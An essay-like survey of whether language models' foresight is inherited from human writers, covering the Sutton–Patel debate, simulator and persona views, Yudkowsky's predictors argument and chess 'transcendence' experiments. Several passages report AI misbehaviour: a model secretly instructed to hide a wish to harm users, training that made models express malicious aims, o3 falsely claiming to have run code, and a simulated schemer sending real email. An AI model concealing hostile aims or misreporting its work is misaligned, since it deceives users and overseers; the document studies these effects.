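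The world model he thinks is missing, which he also calls a transition model, covers physics and more abstract things, such as how to get from California to Edmonton. An agent learns it by acting and seeing what happens.

Patel pointed out that you can ask a language model what a user is likely to reply, and it will make a prediction. Sutton answered that this isn't a prediction in any substantive sense, because the model won't change if the user replies differently. He also didn't accept that predicting the next token counts, because he sees the next token as an action, what the model should say, rather than a forecast of how the world will respond. He added that the models have no goal, since predicting tokens doesn't influence those tokens, and that without a goal there is no right thing to say.

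These replies add the requirements that a world model change when a prediction fails and that it come from the system's own experience. But a system can predict what will follow from an action without meeting either requirement. A road map still shows where each road leads, even though it doesn't change when a bridge closes and the driver using it never surveyed the roads. A model that can't learn from surprises has a serious limitation, because its world model may go out of date, but this doesn't show that it lacks one.

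Sutton also infers what the models contain from how developers train them. This inference is weak, because a system may need to learn a good deal about stoves to predict what people write about them. *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (Patel, 2025), a written response to the interview, objects that Sutton's side defines a world model by the process it thinks necessary to build one, instead of by what the system can do.

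Sutton's distinction still has some merit. If a model writes that a dry seal will crack at −30 °C, it may be predicting what the seal will do or what people say about seals. Where people are right, the two predictions are the same, so correct answers about familiar equipment can't show which one the model is making. Only cases where people are wrong or have written nothing could show that. The claim about content is therefore empirical, and neither man offered evidence from such cases in the interview. Byrnes's argument doesn't depend on whether the claim is true.

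Sutton makes an exception for mathematics. When Patel brought up the models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton accepted that such a system can have the goal of finding a proof. He said that working out what follows from mathematical assumptions is computation, more like ordinary planning, whereas the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned.

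### Facts that no planner put there

One objection to this view is that text contains more than people's choices. It includes weather records and accident statistics as well as trip reports, and a model that learns to predict these also learns about cold and pumps. Some of what makes its advice good therefore comes from conditions on the plateau, recorded by people who were only taking notes.

The LessWrong essay *Where do you get your capabilities from?* answers that learning to predict the world builds a map, which doesn't by itself lead to action. Byrnes makes a similar point with an observer who learns that people standing in a queue get ice cream after a few minutes. This gives her no reason to join unless she already wants ice cream. Similarly, learning that seals crack in the cold doesn't by itself lead a model to recommend anything. On Byrnes's account, the model makes recommendations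 because it imitates people who make them.

The answer is sound, but it weakens the view that the foresight belongs to the writers. A model might advise the party that can't bring fuel on the plane or buy any on arrival to choose a route with running water. It could reach that advice by combining an airline's rule, the fact that melting snow takes fuel, and a habit of giving helpful advice. It could have learned the habit from thousands of writers who had never considered this trip, in which case no writer made the choice. Byrnes could say that people would give the same advice in similar circumstances, but the more broadly he defines "similar", the less informative his claim becomes. If it covers every sensible answer to a new question, no behaviour could count against it.

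The essay itself describes a model using inherited knowledge to make new choices. In Constitutional AI, a model judges its own answers against written principles, without a person judging each one, and Anthropic then trains the model on those judgements. According to the essay, the model learned to recognize harm by imitating people, and the training uses this ability as a model of consequences to steer it away from harmful answers.

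### Patel's case that imitation and reinforcement learning are continuous

In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel objects to treating imitation and learning from consequences as separate kinds of learning. He describes imitation learning as reinforcement learning with a very short horizon. Each episode lasts one token, and the reward depends on how well the model predicted that token.

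There is a precise sense in which he is right. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the token the writer actually used. Have the model pick a token at random according to its probabilities, and give it a reward of 1 if it matches the writer's and 0 if it doesn't. The expected reward is p, so reinforcement learning would adjust the network to raise p. Pretraining raises log p instead. The slopes of the two are related by

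∇ log p = ∇p / p

so for any single token both methods push the network's numbers in the same direction, and pretraining pushes harder when the model thought the token unlikely.

But in this scheme the model gets its reward for matching what the writer wrote, whether or not the stove lights. Its guess also doesn't affect what comes next, because the training text continues as the writer wrote it. So a model trained this way can learn to consider the consequences of its actions only by copying people who considered theirs. Patel accepts that matching a writer isn't "ground truth", a check against how things really are, but he cares about whether imitation helps a model learn from ground truth later.

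He thinks it obviously does. He argues that nobody could have trained a model to win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by reinforcement learning alone, because it would never have got started without a reasonable grasp of human text. He borrows a comparison between pretraining data and fossil fuels, which are finite but carried civilization to the point where it could build solar panels. He also cites two programs that play the board game Go, AlphaGo, which started from human games, and AlphaZero, which started from nothing. Both became superhuman, though AlphaZero was better. So starting from human play did not stop AlphaGo from surpassing people, even if it turned out to be unnecessary.

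Sutton disputes this. He told Patel that prior knowledge requires some truth for it to be knowledge of, and that researchers who start from human knowledge have always ended up locked into it. Byrnes has less reason to disagree. He allows that reinforcement learning may come to account for more of what models do, but worries that this would make them dangerous. Patel's argument does imply that the claim that the foresight comes from the writers will become less true as models learn more from the results of their own actions, because less of their competence will then come from the writers.

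### The regress objection

The woman inherited a lot of her foresight too. Somebody probably told her that seals crack in the cold, or she read it, and other people invented the stove, the language she thinks in and the habit of making lists. If a model's foresight belongs to the writers because the model learned from them, then hers belongs to the people who taught her, and theirs belongs to the people who taught them.

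Patel put a version of this view to Sutton, using the work of the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Someone hunting a seal in the Arctic has to make bait, find the seal and prepare the meat so that it isn't poisonous. According to Patel, Henrich thinks nobody could reason through all these steps. People instead copy their elders, perhaps with small changes, and the knowledge builds up over generations. In his written response, Patel adds that nobody alive invented their own language or legal system, and that acquiring them is more like imitation learning than reinforcement learning from scratch.

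The LessWrong essay would trace the regress back to evolution, which selects by results. It could say the same of a network trained on protein sequences, which has no human planner to imitate. But evolution doesn't foresee anything, and often culture doesn't either. A way of preparing meat can survive because groups that skipped a step fell ill, even if no one ever understood why. The essay's term "consequentialism" covers both foresight and the survival of practices because of their actual consequences, which requires no foresight. Human text is full of the results of both. When a model repeats an old instruction to soak beans overnight, it may be imitating a practice that never involved foresight.

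Sutton accepted Henrich's account but thought it described a small addition to the trial-and-error and prediction learning that people share with other animals. He also denied that infants learn by imitation. A baby may want to reproduce a sound, he said, but nobody gives it examples of the movements that make the sound. He and Byrnes agree on this, for much the same reason. Patel concedes that human imitation isn't next-token prediction, but he doesn't think people spend their lives pursuing a well-defined reward either.

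If Sutton and Byrnes are right about people, they have a reply to the regress. The woman relied on a fact about seals that other people had discovered, but she worked out for herself what would go wrong with this stove during three weeks on the plateau, and she made her own choice. We credit her with foresight because of what she did with the knowledge, wherever she got it. The same standard has to apply to a model. Even if Byrnes is entirely right that a model's competence came from imitating people, it might have learned from them to work through the consequences each time it answers.

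## The view that the model simulates writers who look ahead

If a model learned from people how to work through consequences, then looking ahead may happen while the model writes, not just when people wrote the text it learned from. On the simulator view, a character that the model simulates does this looking ahead. The model continues a text as some writer would have continued it, so if that writer would have worried about what could go wrong, the continuation includes the worrying. The name comes from *Simulators*, an essay that the pseudonymous writer janus published in September 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Janus was writing mostly about GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model.

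### A rule for how text unfolds

A program generates text from a language model by picking a token at random according to the model's probabilities, adding it to the text and running the model again. Janus compares the model to the laws of physics, which determine how one state of the world leads to the next. In this comparison, the state is the text so far, and characters are patterns that appear in the text as it grows. Janus calls these characters simulacra.

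Janus uses an exam to distinguish the model from the characters it simulates. One student's wrong answer doesn't show that the laws of physics rule out the right one, because another student who obeys the same laws got it right. Similarly, a model that writes a reckless packing list for one prompt may write a sensible one for another. Goals and plans belong to the characters, so the traveller's plans don't persist when the scene changes. The model will write for the traveller who protects her stove and for a rival who sabotages it, and it may write that the stove breaks on its own if the story seems to be heading that way.

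Janus supports this view with an argument about pretraining. Pretraining never scores the consequences of the model's own output, so it doesn't train the model to prefer some consequences over others. The model still has to account for the future when the next word depends on what a writer was planning, but only to get that word right. The argument doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, which does score consequences.

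On this view, the foresight in an answer may be that of a simulated writer who never existed. Janus thinks "behaviour cloning" is a misleading name for pretraining because it suggests copying one demonstrator, whereas a prompt can combine familiar words to describe a situation that no writer was ever in. For example, a model can write the packing list of a ship's engineer who is leading four dentists across a plateau, though probably no such person has ever written one.

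Calling the model a simulator doesn't settle how it arrived at its advice. Simulating a planner can involve real planning, just as simulating a calculation can give a real answer. If the model writes out that a dry seal means no pressure and therefore no water, and its advice depends on those steps, then it has worked out consequences, whether we attribute that to the model or to the writer it simulates. If it goes straight to "spare stove parts", it may only have recalled the line.

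The word also invites a misreading. Janus's claim concerns how text develops when a program samples it token by token. It doesn't require the network to contain a working copy of the plateau or of the woman's mind. (Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on AI risk, rejects the word and calls the models predictors.)

### What a predictor gains by inferring the author

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas gives a reason why training should produce something like characters. He claims that language models, while predicting text, sometimes form partial representations of the writer's beliefs, desires and intentions. He also claims that these representations affect what the model writes next, much as a person's beliefs and intentions affect what she writes.

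The benefit to a predictor follows from elementary probability. If each document has one author, then

p(next | text) = Σ p(author | text) × p(next | author, text)

where the sum runs over the kinds of author who might have written the text. The next words depend on who is writing, so a predictor that picks up clues about the author will make better predictions than one that ignores them. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) puts the same point in terms of a persona, meaning the traits, values and style that stay the same across one speaker's documents. The persona and the situation together predict what the speaker will do. A network need not carry out this sum explicitly, but training rewards it for getting close to the result.

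Andreas tested the idea on an artificial encyclopedia. Some of its authors believed one set of propositions, A, others believed a different set, B, and a third type believed everything in both. Each article listed propositions its author believed, without labeling the author's type. He trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 of these articles, each 10 propositions long, then used it to generate new ones. Of the new articles, 31% were consistent with an A-type author and 33% with a B-type author, while the other 36% could only have come from someone who believed both sets. A linear classifier identified the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth token of an article 98% of the time. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for A-type articles, it produced A-type propositions 89% of the time.

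The 98% may be close to the best possible score. Andreas leaves some details open, but this estimate assumes that A and B are the same size and don't overlap, and that each token stands for one proposition. An author who believes both sets will then draw the first five propositions from a single set with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 1/16, and a reader couldn't distinguish that article from one by an author who believes only that set. Authors who believe both sets write a third of the articles, so even a perfect reader would be wrong 1/48 of the time and right about 97.9% of the time.

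The experiment shows that a network can learn to infer hidden authors from text alone, and that this inference controls what it writes. But these authors only list their beliefs. They have no aims and make no plans, so the result is not direct evidence that a network can reproduce an author's planning.

### One unfinished plan, two engineers

Suppose two documents contain the same plan: "Four people, 21 days. All drinking water comes from snow melted on one pump stove. If the stove fails," and the text stops there. Earlier in the first document, the engineer who wrote the plan mentions that she ran the stove in a freezer for a week and measured how much fuel it burned. Earlier in the second, the engineer mentions that his stove is still in its box.

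A model that infers the author should continue the two plans differently. The first might go on, "we fit the second pump, which I have tested at −30 °C. If that fails too, we radio for a pick-up the same day, because we will have only what is in our bottles." The second might go on, "we'll sort something out, but it's brand new."

Some invented numbers show how the inference works. Say careful engineers mention a spare at this point 80% of the time and careless ones 10% of the time, and that half of such plans come from each. Without any clue about the author, a good predictor gives a spare a probability of 45%. If careful engineers are ten times as likely to write the remark about the freezer, the probability that the author is careful rises to 10/11, and the probability of a spare rises to

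(10/11 × 0.8) + (1/11 × 0.1) ≈ 0.74

With an equally strong clue in the other direction, it falls to about 0.16. Predicting a careless author well means writing a bad plan, so the careless continuation is not a malfunction. This is an example of what Janus calls the prediction orthogonality thesis, which holds that a predictor can simulate agents with any goals and any degree of skill, up to the limit of the model's own ability.

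If the model were recalling a stored plan, a remark about a freezer would affect the continuation only if it made the text look more like one stored page than another. If the model is inferring what the author is like, the remark should also affect parts of the plan that have nothing to do with stoves, so that the first engineer sets a date for turning back and the second doesn't. The effect should also appear in plans unlike any that either sort of engineer has written. Such a result would count against recall, but not against a learned rule such as "careful people bring spares and set turn-back dates".

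An experiment by Lin, Hilton and Evans, which Andreas reviews, has the same structure. They collected questions to which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, a language model answered about 38% of them truthfully. That rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a Professor Smith who had deliberated carefully, and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. Neither of these prompts contained information that would help with the questions. The model could therefore give many correct answers that it didn't give by default.

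A more recent experiment concerns authors' hidden aims. Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, secretly instructed the finished assistant version of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model to harbour a wish to harm the user but to act helpfully, since it would have no opportunity. The assistant answered 300 everyday dilemmas, such as what to do when a cashier hands over too much change, and Amram removed any answer that gave the wish away. He then had the pretrained version of the model calculate how probable each answer was after two introductions, one describing an assistant with this secret wish and one describing an ordinary assistant:

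Λ = log P(answer | secret-wish introduction) − log P(answer | ordinary introduction)

He added up Λ over batches of 30 answers. A batch from the secretly hostile assistant scored higher than a batch from an uninstructed assistant about 94% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When he asked models which assistant had written the answers, they did no better than chance.

So a pretrained model's predictions can reflect an author's aims even when the text expresses them too faintly for a direct question to reveal them. But the introduction told the model what to look for, and the "author" was another version of the same model rather than a person. Word choice may also account for part of the signal. In a related test with assistants that loved owls or eagles, the method stopped working on ordinary text once Amram told the assistants not to mention their animals. This result also involves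 a hidden wish rather than a plan, so it is better evidence that models infer things about authors than that they simulate foresight.

### Characters who have not made up their minds

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a chatbot as playing a role. The text at the start of a conversation describes a character, and the model continues as that character would. They recommend this way of talking because it lets people use words such as "believes" and "wants" about the character without attributing beliefs or desires to the network.

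They add that the model resembles an improviser more than an actor who has studied a part. At any point many characters fit the text so far, and each new sentence rules some of them out, so the model doesn't choose one character at the outset. Their example is the guessing game 20 questions. A person who plays it properly thinks of an object and sticks to it. A chatbot that claims to have thought of something gives answers that are consistent with one another. But if the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it will sometimes name a different object that fits the answers equally well.

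The same could happen with a plan. A character on the plateau might say that she has already worked out what to do if the stove fails. If the user asks what her plan is, one run of the model might produce a spare pump and another a route past a hut, and both would fit what she said earlier. In that case she had no plan when she claimed to have one. Shanahan and colleagues note that an easy remedy is to have the model write the object down, perhaps in a passage hidden from the user. The game, which they offer as an illustration without giving counts, shows that a character's words don't prove she has a settled plan. Finding out whether a network ever settles on something before writing it requires looking inside the network.

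Proponents of this view also deny that the underlying simulator has any goals of its own, even simulated ones. They concede that this distinction matters less once a model can act, because a real email sent by a model playing a schemer still reaches its recipient, whether or not anyone meant to send it.

### Planning on the page

Many people write while they are still thinking. Engineers keep design notes, students show their working, and forum users debate a route before choosing it. A model that learns to continue such texts can learn to write out a question, such as what happens if a pump fails, and answer it before giving advice.

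The habit is useful because the network performs only a fixed number of steps for each token, whereas standard planning methods, as Andreas points out, often search through branching possibilities with no fixed limit on computation. Writing down an intermediate result lets the model start the next step from it. Perhaps nobody has written about a trip exactly like the one where the party can't get stove fuel, but each step from "no fuel" to "find running water" is familiar. A character who writes the steps in order can reach a conclusion that none of the texts contain. The network that learned to play Countdown from a solver's full working, including dead ends, is a small example of learning such a habit by imitation.

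It therefore matters which stage of a writer's work the model simulates. The woman's packing list contains her conclusions, and a model that continues it as a list has no place to reason. Janus makes this point about the then-popular idea of having a model write a research article from the distant future that contains the solution to a hard problem. An article presents a result in a different order and in different detail from the work that produced it. A model that starts with the article has to state the answer before working it out, and may then rationalize a guess. Janus recommends having the model simulate the process of finding the solution.

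Current models didn't learn to write out look-ahead from human writers alone, since some of the reasoning they train on came from other models. Whether the written look-ahead determines the choice that follows it is a separate question.

### Where a character's foresight runs out

A character can't have more foresight than the network can compute. Janus includes this limit in the orthogonality thesis, under which a character's skill is "bounded above but not below" by the model's power. If a prompt introduces the world's best expedition planner, the model will imitate her only as well as it can. A character's knowledge also ends where the training data end. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a model trained before the 2022 football World Cup that names France, the 2018 winners, as the current champions. The model is playing a well-informed person from before the 2022 tournament. If that person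 gave travel advice, it would likewise be based on the airline rules of the time.

A model can also copy a careful author's style without doing what made the author careful. In the first engineer's plan, the few tokens that give the amount of fuel depend on arithmetic, while nearly all the others depend on vocabulary, format and tone. Training improves the prediction of every token, so a model can learn to predict most of such a plan while still getting the fuel wrong. Reports of invented checks fit this pattern. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, mention that OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro, which it didn't have. People who have tested their code often say so, and the model copied that claim without doing the test.

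Telling a model to act like a person doesn't reliably make it choose like one. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), researchers told models to respond as human participants would, but this made their choice of goals hardly any more human. These models had been trained as assistants, though, and may be worse at imitating other people than models that have only been pretrained.

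### Assistants as selected personas

Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who work at Anthropic, propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They call this the persona selection model and say that the idea is not new. On this view, a user who asks for a packing list is dealing mainly with the Assistant, and the list reflects the foresight of the kind of person the model represents the Assistant as. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* describes the Assistant as put together from fragments of many speakers, so its caution about stoves might come from engineers and its cheerfulness from other speakers.

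*Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper, describes post-training as shifting weight towards the Assistant while leaving the model's other characters available. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) supports this with posts and comments that models wrote under assigned personas. A classifier picked the right persona out of 43 for 32.6% of the texts, against 2.3% by chance. This shows that the characters still have recognizable voices, but not that they differ in how well they plan.

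Some of the best evidence for persona selection comes from side effects of training. When researchers trained models to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests, the models also began to express a wish to harm people. The same training didn't have this effect when the requests explicitly asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain both results by asking what sort of person would give such a reply. Someone who slips security holes into a stranger's program is probably malicious, while someone who does it on request is following instructions. If they are right, training an assistant to check its work in one field should make it more careful in others, so foresight could spread beyond the training examples.

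The internal activity of language models also provides evidence for this view. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) compared an Olmo 3 model's average internal activity when it wrote as an evil character and as a harmless one. Adding the difference, called a direction, to the model's activity made its answers more evil. They did the same for flattery, rudeness and humour. Such directions first appeared within 0.22% of pretraining, or about 13 billion tokens. Directions taken from early in pretraining still worked on the finished assistant, so post-training evidently reused these traits instead of building them afresh. But none of the traits studied has much to do with planning, and humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining, so more demanding traits may develop differently.

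One result is hard to explain if the model is purely a simulator. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to toss a coin. If it landed heads, the Assistant would calculate a probability involving dice, and if it landed tails, the Assistant would write a program for poisoning a city's water. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the message, it generally favoured the task that the Assistant preferred, whereas the pretrained model it was built from usually gave each outcome about 50%. A faithful simulation of a fair coin would also give each outcome about 50%, whatever the Assistant preferred. The Assistant's preferences may influence everything the model writes, or the model may have acquired preferences of its own, but this test doesn't distinguish between the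 two explanations.

Marks and colleagues therefore leave open how much of an assistant's behaviour the persona explains. By agency they mean having preferences about future states, reasoning about the consequences of actions and acting to bring about the preferred states, which includes foresight. At one extreme, all of an assistant's agency belongs to the Assistant, and the network merely runs it, as an operating system runs a program. At the other, the network has alien goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask. They see some support for the first extreme, because a network that can already simulate goal-directed people can easily satisfy its trainers by simulating one. However, the self-taught AlphaZero shows that agency without a persona is possible, and heavier post-training gives such agency more opportunity to develop. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a sceptical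 reply, argues that a persona wouldn't grow into a superintelligence as a human would, however human it looks now. Marks and colleagues report that their model didn't seem to predict assistants' behaviour any worse during 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training, but they describe this as an impression and give no measurements.

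## The view that prediction can demand more foresight than the writers had

Suppose the woman comes home from the plateau and writes a trip report. When she gets to the words "On day nine the", she only has to remember that the pump lost pressure. A model training on her report wasn't there, so it has to forecast when it assigns a probability to the next words. It will do better if it has learned how cold affects seals and how long pumps of that kind last.

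*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) argues that a model's foresight is not limited by that of the writers it learned from. Such a limit would seem to follow if the model's foresight belonged to the writers, or to characters based on them.

### Why a text can be harder to predict than to write

His argument has four steps:

1. Pretraining scores a model on how much probability it gave to the text that came next. The score can keep improving after the model is as capable as the person who wrote the text.
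2. Some text is harder to predict than to write.
3. So training can go on rewarding improvements in a model that already matches the writers.
4. The writers' ability therefore sets no upper limit on what this training could produce.

Most of the essay gives cases that support step 2. In one, a web page lists the products of pairs of prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. The writer picked two primes and multiplied them, which is easy. The predictor sees the product first and has to factor it, which is so hard for large numbers that some encryption depends on the difficulty.

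More ordinary cases include the results section of a scientific paper, which reports what an experiment found, and a news story about events that perhaps nobody could have predicted. Someone may spend an hour writing a rap verse, but a model has to predict each word in a limited number of serial steps, which Yudkowsky guesses is about 200 for GPT-4. A model also gets a better score if it predicts which mistakes people make. To predict the exact amount of fuel that a careless engineer will pack, it must be able to do the calculation and predict which step he will forget.

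AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a later newsletter article, uses the same argument against the idea that the smartest writers limit how smart a model can get. Yudkowsky also concludes that, because predicting text is different from being a human, and harder, it would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking as humans do.

For foresight, the reports of outcomes matter more than the prime numbers. Suppose one make of pump fails on 10% of winter trips, but its owners believe the figure is 2%. A model that has learned the true rate from trip reports will predict new reports better than one that has learned only the owners' opinion. Its average advantage per report is

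0.1 × log₂(0.10 / 0.02) + 0.9 × log₂(0.90 / 0.98) ≈ 0.12 bits

So training does reward a better forecast than the owners could make, but only slightly. Any predictor's loss on the wording of a long report is hundreds of bits or more, and most of the possible improvement comes from predicting that wording better.

### What training rewards and what a network learns

In a comment beneath the essay, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit agrees that human ability is not a ceiling but thinks parts of the argument are wrong. He points out that people are trained to predict too, since brains work partly by reducing their errors in predicting sensory input. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes this theory, called predictive coding, as a close but inexact analogue of next-token prediction. Kulveit says that without limits on resources, both tasks become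 roughly the task of understanding everything in the observable universe that can be understood. He argues that calling one of them "harder than being an actual human" compares perfect performance at a task with a person's ordinary performance.

Kulveit also objects that you can infer very little about what a real system will learn from the best possible score on its task. The reward for predicting winning lottery numbers is enormous, but that tells you little about the abilities of the people who try. A network has limited computation for reducing its errors. The simplest way to predict someone's systematic mistakes may be to go through the same faulty reasoning, and trying to predict her random mistakes would waste effort. The task alone therefore doesn't determine whether a predictor with limited resources would end up thinking much as people do or very differently.

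Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, illustrates this with a version of rock paper scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But if a trained system wins a third of its games, it does no better than someone who ignores the encrypted move, and we can't infer its skill from the difficulty of perfect play.

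Yudkowsky replied to Kulveit that he was answering the specific argument that a model trained to imitate people can't become smarter than they are because it would never need abilities they lack. He said he had not claimed that predicting text perfectly is harder than perfectly performing the tasks people evolved for. Kulveit agreed that the argument for a human ceiling is wrong, so the four steps still hold. However, they show only that training keeps rewarding improvement past the human level. A particular network may still stop improving at or below that level.

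Later reviews of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* on LessWrong make similar points. One reviewer complains that the title is about what GPTs are, while the argument supports only a claim about their training task. He adds that by 2024 the question had little practical importance, because developers were also using synthetic data and human ratings. That is true of finished models, but the hypothesis of inherited foresight is largely about what pretraining contributes, so the question still matters here.

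Christiano also asks whether a model does its most useful thinking *in order to* predict what people will say or *via* predicting it, which can't be determined from the training objective. He suggests comparing a model's direct forecast of a news story's outcome with the forecast it reaches by predicting a person's step-by-step reasoning. If the written reasoning gives better forecasts, part of the model's ability comes from copying steps that people take. If the direct forecasts are better, the model has learned something about events that it doesn't get from imitating people's reasoning. In 2023 he thought each method was better in some ways. Models had a lot of tacit knowledge that people lacked about news stories, but imitating human reasoning seemed the most useful approach for most economically relevant work.

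### Would a label for the winner help?

Another commenter, titotal, asked how well a future GPT would play chess if it trained on every human game but no games played by computers. He thought it would mostly model the psychology of players such as Magnus Carlsen, and would lose badly to Stockfish. Tom Shlomi replied that texts often give an outcome before the events that led to it. He argued that if game records named the winner before listing the moves, a good enough predictor could produce superhuman play when given the heading "White wins".

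Bayes' rule gives the effect of such a heading on a perfect predictor:

p(move | White wins) = p(move) × p(White wins | move) / p(White wins)

where every term also depends on the current position. Suppose that one player in 1,000 would find a brilliant move, that the move always wins, and that White wins half the games from this position. The heading raises the move's probability from 0.1% to 0.2%, so the model will still almost always play something else. The effect is larger in a nearly lost position, where few other moves win. But the heading also makes mistakes by Black more likely in the model's predictions, so some of the "winning" moves will be ones that work only if Black goes wrong. A label for the outcome helps the model choose among moves people make, but it rarely brings out a move they almost never play.

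### A network that outplayed the players it learned from

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a network that learns only from weak chess players can beat all of them. They started with about a billion human games from Lichess and trained networks of 50 million parameters on games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. Each network learned to predict game records character by character. The records contained the moves and the result, but no ratings, board diagrams or rules.

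The researchers then had each network play 300 games against three levels of Stockfish, and repeated this at several temperatures. Temperature controls how strongly a program favours the network's most likely predictions. At temperature 1, the program picks at random in proportion to the network's probabilities. A temperature of τ usually means raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results so they add up to 1. At temperatures near zero, the program almost always takes the most likely option.

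At a temperature of 0.001, the networks capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached ratings of around 1500, though elsewhere the paper puts the first at about 1450. Neither exceeded its cap without a low temperature, and the network capped at 1500 didn't exceed its cap at all. The ratings use Glicko-2, Lichess's system, which is similar to Elo. The caps are based on people's ratings, while the networks' ratings come from games against an engine, so the exact size of each lead is uncertain. But the lead of about 450 or 500 points for the network capped at 1000 is too large to dismiss for that reason.

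Zhang and colleagues explain the gain as a majority vote. Three players show how this works. In some position, each of them finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise makes a personal error, always the same one, that neither of the others makes. A network that learns from all three equally will predict their average:

| Move | Player A | Player B | Player C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
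| Best move | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| A's error | 60% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| B's error | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| C's error | 0% | 0% | 60% | 20% |

At temperature 1, the network plays the best move 40% of the time, no more often than the players do. This rises to 57% at temperature 0.5 and 84% at 0.25. Near zero, the network always plays the best move, although every player does so less than half the time.

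Now suppose all three players make the same error. The average puts 40% on the best move and 60% on the error, so the network's top choice is always wrong, and it does worse than any of the players. If each player also makes some errors the others don't, the top choice is wrong once the shared error makes up more than two-thirds of each player's errors, because it then gets more than 40% of the average.

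### What the theorem requires

The paper proves a general version of this. Let f₁ to f_k be the experts, each of which gives a probability to every possible move, and let R be the average reward, such as the chance of winning. The learned predictor f transcends its experts if

R(f) > max R(fᵢ)

The proofs assume that all the experts face the same positions, that each is equally likely to supply the label for any position, and that the learner has unlimited data and fits it perfectly. The learner then reproduces the experts' average, so its reward at temperature 1 is the average of their rewards, which can't exceed the best expert's.

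A low enough temperature produces transcendence if and only if always taking the most likely move would beat the best expert. The researchers prove that this holds in two simple cases. The first is a single expert who plays perfectly except for errors spread evenly over all possible moves. Even if this expert picks at random from 30 available moves 90% of the time, it plays the best move 13% of the time and each of the others 3% of the time. In the second case, each expert is perfect on some kinds of position and random on the rest, and the test covers at least two of these kinds.

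Both cases assume that errors are random. Real players often make the same errors because they fall for the same traps, so a proof that voting helps under random errors doesn't show that it helps in practice. The chess experiment is therefore the better evidence.

To find out where the improvement came from, the researchers used Stockfish to evaluate moves from 100 games by the network capped at 1000. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by only 2.15 percentage points per position on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This is what you would expect if the low temperature mostly prevented occasional blunders. The network's agreement with Stockfish's top move rose from 22.6% to 29.6%, so it still usually chose a different move at the lower temperature.

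Zhang and colleagues suggest that the network capped at 1500 failed because a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble a player rated 2000 who makes extra random mistakes, whereas a player rated 1000 does resemble a 1500 who makes them. In positions common enough to compare, moves varied less in the groups with higher caps. This fits the explanation, but those positions come mostly from openings and endgames, and variety doesn't measure how many errors the players share. Alternatively, a network this small, playing without a view of the board, may be unable to get much beyond 1500 whatever games it trains on. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

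### Personal lapses and common blind spots

The same reasoning applies to packing lists. One traveller forgets matches because he packed in a hurry, and another leaves out a spare pump seal because her last pump never failed. If most of the others remember these items, the model's most likely list will include both. That list can be more complete than any single traveller's, and a reader might think the model was unusually careful.

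But suppose most travellers have only ever driven to the start of their route. They write "fill the fuel bottles at home", and few mention that airlines forbid stove fuel. Training on more of these lists would make the model more confident in the advice, but the advice would be no better for someone who is flying. If a minority of travellers gave the right advice, a model that always chose the most likely answer would never repeat it, and a reader would do better to pick a traveller at random. Lin, Hilton and Evans collected questions like this, where the most common answer on the internet is wrong.

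So pooling removes individual lapses but not shared blind spots. The blind spots may matter more for foresight, because a hazard that surprised nearly everyone was missing from nearly everyone's plans.

### Combining what different people know

A model can also do better than the people who wrote its training data by drawing on different people for different things. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways a model can surpass its sources: cancelling their independent errors, selecting the right specialist for each question, and combining facts that no single specialist has. They tested each using text about a fictional world, generated by simulated experts with partial or mistaken knowledge.

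In the test of cancelling errors, each expert got only 20% of the facts right. With 100 experts whose errors were independent, a small language model that always chose the most likely answer got more than 80% of the facts right.

Selecting specialists can work even where non-specialists share a misconception, provided that people write more about what they know. For two experts, a and b, the condition is that the average over questions x of

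(r(a, x) − r(b, x)) × (g(a | x) − g(b | x))

is greater than zero. Here r(a, x) is how well expert a does on the question, and g(a | x) is the share of the text about it that a wrote. Take a stove mechanic who is right about stoves 90% of the time and about frostbite 30% of the time, and a doctor with the reverse record. Over both subjects, each is right 60% of the time. If each writes 80% of the text on their own subject, a model that imitates the mixture exactly will be right on either subject

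0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78%

of the time. It beats both of them without a low temperature, which doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues' proof, because that proof assumes both experts contribute equally to every question. If the mechanic and the doctor wrote half of the text on each subject, the figure would fall back to 60%.

In the experiments, a model got almost every fact right even when each expert knew only 1% of them, so long as there were enough experts and they mostly wrote about what they knew. Real writers probably stray from what they know more often, since web text includes a lot of confident advice from people outside their field.

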